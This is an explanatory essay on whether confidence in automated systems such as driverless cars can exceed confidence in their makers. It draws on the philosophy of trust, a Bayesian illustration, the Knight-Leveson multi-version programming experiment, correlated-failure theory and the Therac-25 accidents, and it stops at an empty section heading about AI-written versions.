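# Trusting automated systems while distrusting the people who build them

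## The argument that trusting a machine means trusting its makers

In a driverless car, software steers, brakes and accelerates, with nobody at the wheel. Sensors send the software new data about the road many times a second, and the software identifies the objects around the car, predicts where they will go and chooses how the car should respond. Several companies now carry paying passengers this way. The usual argument for allowing this is that people drive badly. They get tired, drunk and distracted, and software does not. Waymo, an American driverless taxi company, reports that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

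Many people object to trusting machines over humans because engineers are human too. People wrote the program, other people tested it, and managers under pressure to please investors decided it was ready. On this view, someone who distrusts human drivers has no reason to trust human programmers more. The worry is older than driverless cars. In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson, who helped create Unix, said that trusting the people who wrote a program may matter more than any assurance about the program itself. Engineers have met the same difficulty with voting machines and computer-checked proofs.

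The reply goes by the name of the *verification argument* in what follows, because its force comes from a claim about checking. Written out, with *makers* standing for the engineers and the company that design, build, test and update a system, it runs:

1. People write the software that drives the car.
2. People make mistakes, and some of them deceive.
3. People also carry out every check on the software, whether they read the code, run the tests or count the crashes.
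4. So nobody's confidence in the car should exceed their confidence in the people who made and checked it.

The argument needs the further premise that work can never be more dependable than the people who do it. That is plausible for someone whose work nobody checks, but often false for people who check one another. Suppose that two reviewers each miss one mistake in ten, independently of each other. Only one mistake in a hundred then gets past both, so a person who would not rely on either reviewer alone may sensibly rely on the pair. If the reviewers share a training and a deadline, however, they will tend to miss the same mistakes, and the second will add little. Deception is harder to guard against than error, because honest mistakes fall more or less anywhere, while a manager who wants to hide a fault can target the check that would expose it.

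### Coders, drivers and the stranger in the office

Car Bibles' *Drivers are prone to error, but so are coders* (2017), a post on a motoring blog, answers the familiar claim that human error causes most crashes by saying that "100% of software defects are the result of human error". Programmers have put untold thousands of hours into phones and operating systems, which still freeze and crash even though their inputs are in a fixed format and much tidier than the conditions on a road. A bug in a car can also kill somebody, while one in a thermostat just leaves the house cold. The post gives less space to motive, but it argues that the corporations writing the software may cut corners to hit a quarterly deadline.

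Yet the same blogger judges human drivers by results. The post says that some drivers are much more dangerous than others, and that we know which ones because insurers charge them more. It says the worst are in their twenties, so a higher minimum driving age would make the roads safer. Insurers can judge young drivers this way without knowing how they think, and could judge software the same way. In 2017, cars had done very little driving with nobody at the wheel, so the blogger's complaint that no one had shown the software to be any better was fair at the time, but later evidence could answer it.

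Two readers debated this in the comments. One replied that phones have bugs because people tolerate them, whereas aircraft, spacecraft and nuclear plants use mature, heavily tested software with backup systems because nobody would accept less. The same reader was uneasy about Google bringing the habits of consumer software to cars. The other doubted the comparison, because aircraft have pilots who can take over and spacecraft have hand-picked teams and almost unlimited budgets, while carmakers build by the million out of parts from hundreds of suppliers. Neither disputed that programmers are fallible. But people write both phone apps and flight controls, with very different results, so we can't infer from human fallibility alone how often a particular product will go wrong.

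*Self-driving cars* (2018), an essay in favour of open-source vehicle software, argues that no car drives itself, because a person wrote the software that pilots it. The passenger knows who employed that person but nothing else about them. They may have written the software at half past five on a Friday, while thinking about going home. The question for the passenger is, "Do you trust that person with your life?" A passenger who hesitates can rely on the company's hiring, but does not know how the company hires. They can also rely on code review, but have to presume that the company does it and that it never fails. The passenger is left trusting the company itself, which may have made it illegal for anyone outside to see how the software works.

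The essayist proposes a law requiring open-source code, which anyone may read and reuse, in any vehicle that software can pilot and that can contain or hurt a person. An expert with no business ties to the manufacturer would audit the code, and would need the legal right to reuse what they learned, since the threat of a copyright suit would scare off most auditors. The auditor would then build the program independently, on a computer they trust, and confirm that the result exactly matches the software in the car. Programmers call this a reproducible build. Without it, the essayist points out, the buyer still has to trust the manufacturer.

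That remedy is hard to reconcile with the argument before it. If an outside audit would help, then a buyer can come to have more confidence in the car than in the company that made it. The auditor is also a person and uses tools that other people wrote, but has different interests from the company's, a difference that the phrase "people made every check" leaves out. The essayist says the car would still not be perfectly safe after an audit, because all software has bugs, but the owner would know "the driver was acting in good faith", which is different from knowing that the car is safe.

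### Bugs, failure rates and driving tests

A *bug* is a mistake in a program that makes it behave wrongly on some inputs. The *failure rate* is how often the system goes wrong in use, per mile, per hour or per request. Suppose a car's software always mistakes a cyclist carrying a ladder for a parked van, and the car meets such a cyclist once in ten million miles. That bug adds one failure per ten million miles. A car with a hundred equally rare bugs fails once in 100,000 miles, while a car with one bug that causes a failure every thousand miles fails a hundred times as often. The 2017 post is right that people cause all software defects, but a passenger can learn almost nothing from that about the risk of the ride.

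A *specification* states what a system should do, such as "stop before the line when the light is red", and *verification* is checking the system against it. To verify a self-driving car, engineers can test it at a thousand red lights, read through the code that handles them, or try to prove mathematically that the program stops the car in every case. The car could pass all these checks and still drive into a road worker holding up a stop sign if nobody included hand-held signs in the specification.

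The *operating record* is what the system has done in real use, such as three crashes in a million miles of city driving. The figure is meaningful only when compared with a *human benchmark*, the crash rate of human drivers, preferably on the same kind of street. It also matters who keeps the record. *Independent evidence* is evidence that the maker neither produced nor could have altered, such as an insurer's own claims files. A good average record can still conceal the risk of a *common-cause failure*, in which many copies or parts of a system fail together for the same reason. A driver's poor eyesight affects only one driver, but a program that misidentifies a cyclist carrying a ladder does so in every car that runs it.

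The objection to the verification argument is that people can trust a machine because of its record or its test results, without trusting its makers. Hardly anyone who steps into a lift asks about the engineer's character, because lifts work day after day. An inspector who could never have designed a bridge can still park loaded lorries on it and measure how far it sags, and the test is the same whether or not the designer was honest.

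The software research company Galois makes a similar point about human drivers in *Should It Be Easier to Trust Machines or Harder to Trust Humans?*, which grew out of a 2021 workshop talk. Examiners license people who do the right thing in a range of situations, without asking them to explain each decision. The explanations would not be worth much anyway, since psychologists find that people confabulate, sincerely explaining their own conduct in ways the evidence does not support. If demonstrated ability is enough for human drivers, it is hard to see why software should have to meet a different standard.

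The driving test is a good precedent for judging machines by their performance, but a machine needs a far longer trial than a seventeen-year-old does. A driving examiner can stop after a short drive because somebody who handles a dozen junctions sensibly almost certainly has the rest of ordinary human perception as well. Software can handle the same junctions and still lack abilities that no examiner would think to test. For example, researchers painted a model turtle so that one of Google's image-recognition programs nearly always classified it as a rifle, whatever the angle or lighting, which is a mistake no person who can recognise a turtle would make.

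There are also cases where a system has no track record yet. Nickel's *Trust in engineering* describes the first Quebec Bridge, which collapsed during construction in 1907 and killed dozens of workers. The consulting engineer, Theodore Cooper, had extended a known type of cantilever design beyond the range in which anyone had used it, without enough testing, and was out of touch with the people on site who saw the metal straining. Although bridges in general had a decent record, this one had none, so the workers on it were depending on Cooper's judgement whether they knew it or not.

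### What a machine can owe

Philosophers distinguish reliance from trust. *Reliance* is acting on the expectation that something will work, without assuming that it owes anyone anything. *Trust* is reliance on someone whom one can hold to a commitment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, most philosophers treat trust as reliance plus some extra factor, but disagree about what it is. Annette Baier, who began much of the modern discussion, located it in how people react when they are let down. A person is disappointed by an alarm clock that fails to ring, but betrayed by a friend who promised to wake him and did not bother.

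Ordinary speech and much research ignore the distinction between trust and reliance. When Walker, Steinke and colleagues write that a driver's trust in an automated vehicle should match the vehicle's technical reliability, they mean reliance. In *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, Viehoff (2023) observes that people naturally say they trust Google Maps. Viehoff adds a point that stricter philosophers tend to miss, which is that if we can trust only people, it becomes awkward to say that we *distrust* a machine, and distrusting machines is sometimes very useful.

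Joseph Pitt comes closest to the verification argument among the philosophers who have written on the subject. In *It's not about technology*, Pitt (2010) holds that "Can we trust technology?" has no answer, because the question is open-ended and there is no such thing as technology in general. He argues that the question is fundamentally about trusting people, and that it must then be about trusting a particular person to do a particular thing. Cook (2010), replying in the same journal issue, disagreed with Pitt about the nature of trust but accepted his conclusion.

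Pitt is right to demand specific questions, but that demand weakens the verification argument more than it supports it. "I distrust people" is as open-ended as "I trust technology". Someone may doubt that a car company would admit fault after a crash without doubting that it can make a car that stops at red lights. Counting how often the car stops at red lights will often settle the second question better than any study of the company's character. Pitt's position is stronger when the question is about commitments, since only people make those.

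Philip Nickel, a philosopher at Eindhoven University of Technology, describes trust in engineering as linear but indirect. It runs from the user to the technology, and from the technology to the engineers behind it, whom the user never meets. This trust becomes visible in the anger that follows a failure. After the Quebec Bridge collapse, people turned against Cooper and against engineers generally. After Volkswagen's emissions cheating and the bridge collapse in Genoa, they also blamed companies and government overseers, or blamed them instead. Many people and institutions now stand behind an artefact, and the user's trust is spread thinly across them.

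Nickel (2011), in *Trust in Technological Systems*, argues that trust in a machine is not simply trust in its makers. He considers Gloria Origgi's view that a person who trusts a bridge is really trusting those who built and maintain it, and tries the idea on his Honda. When he turns the key, he relies on the car to fire the ignition. He does not rely on Honda's employees to do it, because firing the ignition is something the car does. One can trust a thing to do something only if one could rely on that thing to do it, so whatever trust there is in the ignition must be trust in the car. Nickel also argues that people feel entitled to a machine's performance and do not merely predict it. A man who bets on heads has no reason to be angry with the coin when it lands tails. If a vending machine refuses the same coin, his irritation makes sense, because being accepted by vending machines is part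 of what coins are for.

Defenders of the verification argument can agree that the passenger in the Honda example relies on the car, but say that the passenger's reasons for relying on it all come from people. Nickel's later chapter gives conditions for when trust in an automated system is well grounded. The user needs some support for the expectation that the system can do the task. Nickel says this support can come from the user's own experience of the system, the judgement of people equally well placed to know, or the designers' commitment to take the user's interests into account. A passenger who lacks the designers' commitment can therefore rely on another kind of support.

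The makers matter to Nickel's other condition, which requires that a user who knew the reasons that influenced the system would recognise them as relevant and weighty from the standpoint of the user's own interests. A driverless taxi that never crashes but always takes the road past a shop that pays the taxi company fails this condition, because somebody designed it to serve an interest other than the passenger's, which its crash record would not reveal.

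Mark Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) draws a sharper line between people and machines. Ryan breaks trust into five components. The person who trusts has confidence in the other party, believes it competent, is vulnerable to what it does, may feel betrayed by it, and believes it acts from goodwill or a sense of obligation. Ryan argues that artificial intelligence can meet the first three conditions, but it cannot betray anyone and has no such motives, so people can rely on it but cannot trust it. Ryan warns that saying otherwise lets companies avoid responsibility. If a highly automated car crashes because its decision-making was at fault, it would be absurd for the manufacturer to excuse itself by pointing to the car's autonomy.

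Ryan is answering a serious objection from Andreas Matthias, who had argued that nobody controls a learning machine enough to be fairly held responsible for what it does. Ryan replies that companies choose to release such machines, that every other manufacturer has to answer for its products, and that if the prospect of liability slows a company down, it should slow down. This seems right as an argument about who should pay and apologise, but it doesn't change the crash rate.

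One of Ryan's own examples, taken from the literature on trust, complicates the distinction between trusting people and relying on machines. A sexist employer treats his female staff well because he is afraid of the law. They can rely on him but would be foolish to trust him. A passenger can take the same attitude to a car company, relying on its fear of lawsuits and regulators without believing anything good about its motives. "Confidence in the makers" can therefore mean confidence in their goodwill or confidence in their conduct, and the verification argument gets its plausibility from both meanings.

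Pepijn Al reaches Ryan's conclusion by asking what trust is for. *(E)-Trust and Its Function* (Al, 2023) argues that trust helps people cope with depending on one another, but only when the trusted party responds to it. Al's shorter summary, *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, describes trust as a message. Trusting a friend with a secret tells her "I'm counting on you", which gives a decent friend one more reason to keep quiet, whereas counting on a car does not make it any less likely to break down. Likewise, blame may change a developer's behaviour, but it will not change the route that Google Maps picks tomorrow. Al concludes that trust and blame should go to the developers and to the organisations that use their systems.

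Al accepts that, on this view, a hospital that delivered perfect care would still not be trustworthy if its staff were indifferent to their patients' trust. That may be right, but most patients would still go there. The example is useful because it separates, as far as possible, how well something works from the attitude of the people behind it. Al's account also fits trust in friends better than trust in strangers at a car company. The programmer in the 2018 essay never learns that a particular passenger is relying on them. If anyone does learn of it, it is through lost fares, lawsuits and inspectors.

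Kelp and Simion (2025) understand trustworthiness as a disposition to meet one's obligations, and argue that artificial intelligence can have obligations. Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, finds it "somewhat disheartening" that the dispute persists. He proposes treating reliance as the basic notion and trust as a measure of how efficiently one relies, for instance by spending little effort on watching the machine. A passenger who reads every crash report about a self-driving car would then trust it less than one who sleeps through the ride, though the first may well have better grounds for getting in.

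"Can I trust the car?" combines the question of whether the car will work, which a failure rate can answer, with the question of who has a duty to answer for it. A company could compensate every victim promptly and still run cars that hit people twice as often as human drivers do. Another could use its lawyers to avoid responsibility and still run excellent cars. Ryan and Al are mostly concerned with accountability, and there the verification argument is correct, because only people and their institutions can be held accountable. But the argument's conclusion is about how confident a passenger should be of arriving safely, which depends on the car's reliability.

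### Whether a good record is enough

If "Will it work?" is a question about performance, a long enough record ought to answer it. A recent exchange in the journal *Philosophy & Technology* concerns whether this holds for systems that nobody understands. Much of a modern driverless car's software is like this. Engineers train it on examples instead of writing its rules, and they often cannot say why it did what it did. Baron (2025), in *Trust, Explainability and AI*, argues that some kinds of trust require an explanation of how a system works, but that the kinds suited to artificial intelligence do not.

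Sam Baron gave the reasoning at more length in a radio interview, Philosopher's Zone's *AI, reliability and trust* (2025). To trust a person in the full sense, one has to understand why they act, since part of what one trusts them to do is act from goodwill. One can rely on a machine without that understanding. A diagnostic program's reliability, for example, can be measured by comparing its diagnoses with the diseases patients turn out to have. Baron doesn't think even an expert has to understand how the system works. Suppose someone finds an alien device in a field and discovers over time that it is very good at suggesting recipes they like. They may go on relying on it even though nobody could explain it, even in principle. Baron allows that knowing an explanation exists makes relying easier, but it isn't strictly necessary. The proper target of the stronger, interpersonal kind of trust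 is the people who design and deploy the system.

Ning Fan replied in *Explainability Is Necessary for AI's Trustworthiness* (2025) that opaque systems are not appropriate objects of trust. Robertson (2025) defended Baron in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, arguing that, given a sound inductive basis, the case for trusting unexplainable systems is stronger than Fan holds. *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines* (2024) states in its subtitle that machines need not be morally trustworthy and that communicating reliability is enough. Duede (2022), however, writing about scientists who use deep learning models, which engineers train on examples, denies that past reliability alone can justify depending on those models.

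Baron and Robertson seem to have the stronger argument about driverless cars, as long as the phrase about a sound inductive basis is read strictly. Past miles are a sound basis for predicting future miles if there were enough of them and the future miles resemble them. The resemblance fails when it snows in a city where the cars have driven only in sunshine. It also fails after a software update, because the record belongs to the old program. In these cases an explanation can help even if reliance does not strictly require one. Someone who knows why a car brakes for pedestrians has some idea whether it will brake for them in snow, which they could not tell from the record alone.

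The recipe device also has the advantage that the person who found it does the tasting, and so keeps the record. A passenger cannot do that for a car. Serious crashes are so rare that a few hundred uneventful rides provide almost no evidence about whether the car is safer than a human driver. The passenger needs a tally of millions of miles, which somebody else, very often the company, has to compile.

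### How much a distrusted maker can prove

The following illustration uses invented numbers. Two people disagree about whether a certain driverless car is safe, meaning that it crashes less often than the human benchmark. A sceptic puts the chance at 20% and a believer at 80%. As odds, that is 1 to 4 for the sceptic and 4 to 1 for the believer. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, tells each of them to multiply their odds by a single number, which is how many times likelier the new evidence is if the car is safe than if it is not:

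new odds = old odds × P(evidence, if safe) ÷ P(evidence, if unsafe)

Suppose the car passes a trial that a safe car always passes and an unsafe one passes once in a thousand attempts, and that the result is independent evidence. The multiplier is then 1,000. The sceptic's odds rise from 0.25 to 250, a probability of 99.6%, and the believer's rise from 4 to 4,000, or 99.98%. Their probabilities started 60 percentage points apart and end less than half a point apart, though the sceptic's opinion of engineers need not have improved.

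Now suppose that the maker runs the same trial and announces the result, and that both people see a 30% chance that this maker would announce success whatever the trial showed. A safe car is still certain to produce a report of success, but an unsafe one now produces it with probability 0.3 + (0.7 × 0.001), or about 0.3007. The multiplier falls from 1,000 to 1 ÷ 0.3007, or about 3.3. After the same report, the sceptic puts the chance that the car is safe at 45%, and the believer puts it at 93%.

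| Chance the maker would report success regardless | What the report multiplies the odds by | Sceptic (from 20%) | Believer (from 80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.3 | 45% | 93% |
| 10% | 9.9 | 71% | 97.5% |
| 1% | 91 | 96% | 99.7% |
| Zero (independent evidence) | 1,000 | 99.6% | 99.98% |

A harder trial would barely make the report more convincing. If *q* is the chance that the maker would claim success whatever the result, the multiplier can never exceed 1 ÷ *q*, which is 3.33 when *q* is 30%. Replacing the trial with one that an unsafe car passes once in a million attempts would raise the multiplier only from 3.326 to 3.333. More reports from the same maker would not help either, because a company willing to announce one false success is presumably willing to announce ten. An admission of failure, however, would convince both people at once that the car is unsafe, because in this example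 a safe car never fails the trial and the maker has no wish to invent a failure.

So distrust of people does limit what a passenger can know, because it limits how much those people's own evidence can prove. This limit may matter most to a passenger who has nothing but the company's announcements, but it is weaker than the conclusion of the verification argument. Suppose that three separate bodies each run the trial and report a pass, and that the sceptic suspects each of them as much as the maker, giving each a 30% chance of reporting success regardless. If the three are unconnected, each report multiplies the sceptic's odds by about 3.3. Together they multiply the odds by roughly 37, which raises the sceptic's confidence in the car from 20% to 90%. The sceptic is then more confident in the car than in the honesty of any one of the bodies that vouched for it, which remains at 70%. This calculation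 is valid only if the three bodies go wrong independently. A shared funder would invalidate it, and shared methods might too, since people who have learned the same methods and face the same difficult problem can make the same mistake without ever having met.

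## Faulty programmers and dependable programs: the 27-version experiment

The verification argument works only if fallible people produce equally fallible systems. Readers of LessWrong, a discussion site, debated a similar idea under a post called *Humans can drive cars*. Its author remembered being baffled as a child that adults who dropped things and bumped into things could keep a car on the road at speed. The explanation was mostly that people are more capable than they look and that driving doesn't require very precise steering. The author hoped to be similarly overestimating the difficulty of building safe AI. One commenter did not share that hope, because writing software without bugs seemed to be an exception, something people are terrible at.

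A second commenter added that almost anyone can drive decently after a hundred hours of practice, but almost everyone is still a terrible programmer after that long. Others suggested that this is because a car that drifts slightly stays on the road and the driver corrects it, whereas a computer does exactly what the programmer typed, so a tiny slip can do any amount of damage. Somebody claimed that bug-free software is possible for those who will pay for it, such as NASA and the military. Another reader replied that good business software has 10 to 15 bugs per 1,000 lines, scientific software has 1 to 5, and military software has 0.2 to 3. At the military rate, a million-line program would still contain between 200 and 3,000 bugs.

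Comparing these figures with the years an ordinary driver goes between crashes is unfair, because it sets programmers' mistakes against drivers' accidents. As one commenter pointed out, drivers make errors too, and people rarely measure how many. Drivers brake late, drift and forget to check their mirrors, mostly without consequence. A fair comparison would require knowing how often bugs have consequences.

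### Bugs that almost never matter

Edward Adams of IBM published the classic evidence in a 1984 study of errors that customers met while using the company's large software products. Fenton and Neil (1999), in *Software metrics*, summarise his finding that a small proportion of the bugs cause most of the failures. About a third of the bugs caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running, a figure that Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, call dramatic. Adams concluded that once a product has been in use for long enough, a typical customer does better to repair the bugs they run into than to install every available fix, because the fixes can contain new bugs.

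The evidence is well known but limited. A contributor to *What do we know about software reliability?*, a discussion on a system-safety mailing list, calls Adams's data set tiny, though it is one of the few public ones that record how much customers used the software. IBM had that information because it charged by machine usage. Most bug databases lack usage data, which is needed to calculate a failure rate from a number of bugs.

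A bug that appears once in 5,000 years is effectively harmless to someone with one computer, but across 10,000 computers running day and night it will appear about twice a year. The number of bugs also matters when it is large enough, since a program with a thousand such bugs will fail about once every five years on a single machine.

But bug counts can mislead. Fenton and Neil describe a case study of two releases of a major commercial system with many hundreds of modules. Almost all the bugs that testers found before release were in modules that then gave almost no trouble in use. The testers had probably worked hardest on those modules and removed the bugs, but the researchers had no record of testing effort to confirm this. A car company that reports finding many bugs may therefore have worse software than its rivals, or it may have looked harder.

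Testing also tends to find the worst bugs first, because they show up most often, so reliability improves quickly early on and more slowly later. Littlewood and Strigini give figures from the testing of a command and control system. After 40 failures and repairs, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units of running time. After 130, it was 1,054 units, less than four times as long, but getting there had taken nearly twelve times as much testing. Each repair removed a rarer bug than the one before, and any repair could have introduced a new one.

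Bev Littlewood, a specialist in software reliability, accepts the verification argument's account of where bugs come from. Hardware wears out, but software is pure design, so every software failure results from a human intellectual failure. Yet in *Evaluation of Software Dependability*, Littlewood (1996) also judges that computers have so far mostly justified people's trust, with surprisingly few catastrophes caused by software. Fallible programmers had produced a lot of quite dependable software through the ordinary practice of running it and fixing what broke. Aircraft controls and nuclear shutdown systems need software that is more dependable than that, and some engineers hoped to produce it by using more programmers.

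### Three programs and a vote

In *multi-version* or *N-version programming*, several teams separately write the same program from the same specification. The system runs every version on each input and uses the output that most of them produce. Engineers had long protected hardware in a similar way, by fitting three components where one would do.

Suppose that three programs each fail on one input in 10,000, and that they fail independently. The vote goes wrong only when at least two of them fail on the same input. Any particular pair does this once in 100 million inputs (1/10,000 × 1/10,000). There are three possible pairs, so the vote fails about three times in 100 million. This makes the three programs together over 3,000 times more reliable than any one of them, without requiring better programmers.

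If this worked, it would refute the verification argument's premise. Some people were already relying on it in the 1980s. The Airbus A310 had two separately written programs controlling its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed by too much. Swedish State Railways ran two programs for the signals around Gothenburg and turned the lights red when the results differed. Some advocates argued that teams could test each version less thoroughly, since the vote would compensate for weaknesses in individual versions. One suggestion was to buy the versions by mail order from hobbyists.

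All of this assumes that separately written programs fail independently. John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, doubted it. They suspected that people solving a hard problem tend to make mistakes in the same places, even if they never speak to each other.

### What happened in a million tests

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), had 27 students, nine in Virginia and eighteen in California, each write a program from the same specification. The program, a task that came from an aerospace company, had to read simulated radar echoes, check them against fifteen geometrical conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the project, and the experimenters answered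 questions by email to avoid giving accidental hints. Each finished program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each student so that the tests would not filter the same bugs out of every program.

The experimenters then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests in an earlier study. Each program had to produce 241 results for every input, and even one wrong result counted as a failure. The experimenters estimated that a million such inputs, each representing an unusual event on the radar, amounted to about twenty years of real use.

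Most of the programs were very good:

| Failures in a million tests | Number of programs | Failures of each program |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 |
| 1 to 10 | 2 | 2; 4 |
| 11 to 100 | 6 | 53; 62; 71; 80; 92; 97 |
| 101 to 1,000 | 9 | 115; 260; 264; 269; 323; 427; 554; 883; 936 |
| Over 1,000 | 4 | 1,149; 1,368; 2,297; 9,656 |

Even the worst program gave entirely correct results on 99% of the inputs. The students had estimated their programs' reliability at between 75% and 100%, and most of the programs did better than estimated. The number of bugs in a program was a poor guide to how often it failed. The program with the most bugs had seven and failed 883 times, while another with only three failed 9,656 times.

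The trouble was in when they failed. From the programs' individual failure rates, independence would predict about 126 tests in which two or more programs failed together. There were 1,255:

| Programs failing on the same input | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tests | 551 | 343 | 242 | 73 | 32 | 12 | 2 |

To judge whether luck could explain the excess, Knight and Leveson computed a *z* statistic, which measures how many standard deviations a result lies from its predicted value. They got 100.51, and any value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

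One program from Virginia failed on 323 of the million inputs, and one from California failed on 936. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would probably never have failed on the same input. In fact, the California program failed on all 323 inputs on which the Virginia program failed.

Copying can't easily explain this, since the students were on opposite sides of the country. About half of the 45 bugs involved more than one program, and these shared bugs were mostly subtle. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in pure mathematics but not on a computer that rounds numbers. More than one student, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, allowed for an angle of zero but forgot that it might also be 180 degrees. Nothing in the specification had misled them. By contrast, one typical unshared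 bug was a typo, an *i* instead of a *j*.

Voting still helped. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson give an average failure rate of 0.0007 for a single program and 0.00004 for a vote of three, which is about seventeen times lower. If the programs had failed independently, each at the average rate, a vote of three would have failed only about 1.5 times in a million instead of 40. So a group of fallible students produced something more dependable than a typical member could, but an engineer who assumed the programs failed independently would have underestimated the failure rate of the vote by a factor of more than twenty.

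### The defenders' objections

The experiment annoyed people who had built careers on the method, especially Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and three of his former students. They argued that Knight and Leveson had tested a "casual programming process" rather than proper multi-version programming, which requires strict rules for how teams develop software and communicate. Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed the published definition, and that their programs compared well with those in the UCLA experiments that had reported failure rates. In one of those experiments, the average program failed on 27% of its test inputs, though Knight and Leveson acknowledged that the inputs might have been chosen to be difficult.

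The critics also said that their own results were different. In a UCLA study of six programs, the teams had removed 82 bugs before the programs were accepted, and only one pair of those bugs was identical. But the reliability of a vote depends on whether programs fail on the same input, and two quite different bugs can cause that. Knight and Leveson had been puzzled to find such coinciding failures caused by bugs in unrelated parts of the programs. The UCLA team had not tested for independence or published failure rates, so nobody could say whether its programs would have done any better.

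A third complaint was that the programs were tested too little, with only 200 trial inputs before acceptance. But the students had also tested their own work, and more testing may not remove the bugs that make several versions fail together. In a separate comparison using eight versions of a program, Timothy Shimeall and Leveson found that even extensive testing was unlikely to catch such bugs. If a programmer overlooks the 180-degree case, the person writing the tests may well overlook it too.

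The defenders had a stronger objection about the size of the task. The specification was only six pages long and the programs ran to a few hundred lines, which might leave little room for different approaches. Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA specification ran to 64 pages because it told programmers how to do the job as well as what to do, which left their programs less room to differ. This seems right, but small programs written by students are still limited evidence about aircraft software. Knight and Leveson had themselves said that their conclusion applied to one problem and that they did not know whether it would extend to others.

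The best evidence that it does extend came from NASA, which had 20 programs written at four universities using methods close to those at UCLA. The researchers, who included John Kelly, one of the critics, again found that the programs did not fail independently.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that very reliable programs fail independently. If two programs each fail on one in a million inputs, independence means that they fail together on one in a trillion, and checking that would take trillions of tests. An engineer could instead test the combined system directly, but would then gain nothing from multiplying the two failure rates.

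### Why separate teams fail together

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985), Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already worked out how programs written by independent people can fail on the same inputs. They imagined a large population of programmers who might be given a job. For each input *x*, θ(*x*) is the fraction of them whose program would fail on it, which measures how difficult the input is. Easy inputs have a θ near zero, and an input that one programmer in five would get wrong has a θ of 0.2.

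Now pick two programmers at random and run their programs on a random input. The chance that a single program fails is the average of θ over all inputs, which can be called *p*. For a given input, the two programs fail independently, so the chance that both fail on it is θ(*x*)². Averaging this over all inputs gives:

P(both fail) = average of θ(*x*)² = *p*² + variance of θ(*x*)

The second step follows from the definition of variance, the average of the squares minus the square of the average. If the versions failed independently, the result would be *p*² alone. The extra term measures how much difficulty varies from one input to another, and is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee thought this unlikely in most applications.

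For example, suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, that each program fails on 1% of the hard ones, and that no program ever fails on the rest. Each program then fails on one input in 10,000 overall. If failures were independent across all inputs, two programs would fail together on one input in 100 million. But they can fail together only on hard inputs, which are one in 100, and both fail on one in 10,000 of those, so they fail together on one input in a million. That is 100 times the rate for independent failures, even though the programmers never met and made their mistakes separately.

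Eckhardt and Lee also estimated how this would affect a vote among programs, using a pattern of difficulty that they considered reasonable but had no data to confirm. In their example, a single program would fail on two of every 10,000 inputs. A vote among five would reduce the failure rate about 100-fold, compared with more than 100,000-fold if the programs failed independently. Reducing the rate below one in a billion would take seventeen programs instead of five. On inputs where most programs fail, adding programs makes the vote more likely to fail. If 60% of programs fail on an input, for example, a vote among three fails about 65% of the time.

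The same formula applies to people who check one another's work. The earlier example of two reviewers who each miss one mistake in ten implicitly assumed that all mistakes are equally hard to spot. Suppose instead that nine mistakes in ten are obvious to any reviewer and the tenth is of a kind that nobody in the profession notices. Each reviewer still misses one in ten, but so does the pair, and so would a committee of fifty. The verification argument is strongest where checkers all miss the same mistakes.

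Using several versions of a program helps more when each version has difficulty with different inputs. Eckhardt and Lee point out that two particular programs may happen to fail on entirely separate inputs, so that they never fail together. At the other extreme, identical copies of a program share every bug. Knight and Leveson recommended learning from hardware designers, who look for ways several parts could fail at once and then change the design.

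### The interlocks on the Therac-25

A backup that works on a different principle can hide a bug for years. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada between June 1985 and January 1987. At least three of them died as a result. Leveson later investigated the accidents with Clark Turner.

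The machine could treat a patient with a beam of electrons or with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a far stronger electron beam at a metal target, which had to be in place before the beam came on. At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, in 1986, an experienced operator typed *x* for X-rays by mistake, then moved the cursor back and changed it to *e* for electrons. The correction appeared on the screen, but the operator had made it within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets, and part of the software never registered the change. The patient received the strong beam with no target in the way. The same thing happened to a second patient at the clinic a few weeks later.

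A slow typist would never have triggered this bug. The manufacturer's engineers could not reproduce it at first. The clinic's physicist and the operator reproduced it only by practising the sequence until they could type it fast enough.

An older model, the Therac-20, had the same bug. It also had *hardware interlocks*, separate circuits and mechanical devices that stopped the beam from coming on in an unsafe arrangement, whatever the software did. After the Tyler accidents, a physicist in Chicago realised that students learning on a Therac-20 kept blowing its fuses because they were typing odd sequences of corrections and the interlocks were shutting off the beam. No patient was hurt, so nobody had looked for a bug. On the Therac-25, the manufacturer left out those interlocks and relied on software instead.

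How often a bug causes failures therefore depends on the system around it. The Therac-20's good record reflected the software and the interlocks working together, so it did not show that the software would be safe alone. The interlocks worked as a second check because fast typing did not make them more likely to fail. A second program, written to the same specification by someone who also assumed that operators type slowly, might well have let the beam through.

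The people responsible were slow to suspect the software. The company's 1983 safety analysis had left out programming errors, partly because the company assumed that testing and use in the field had reduced them. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in 1985, the company blamed a small switch, changed the design and announced that the machine was at least 100,000 times safer. The Tyler overdoses came the following year. In January 1987, a patient in Yakima, Washington, received an overdose because of a different bug. A counter in the program returned to zero on every 256th pass, and the program skipped a safety check when the counter was at zero.

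### When AI models write the versions

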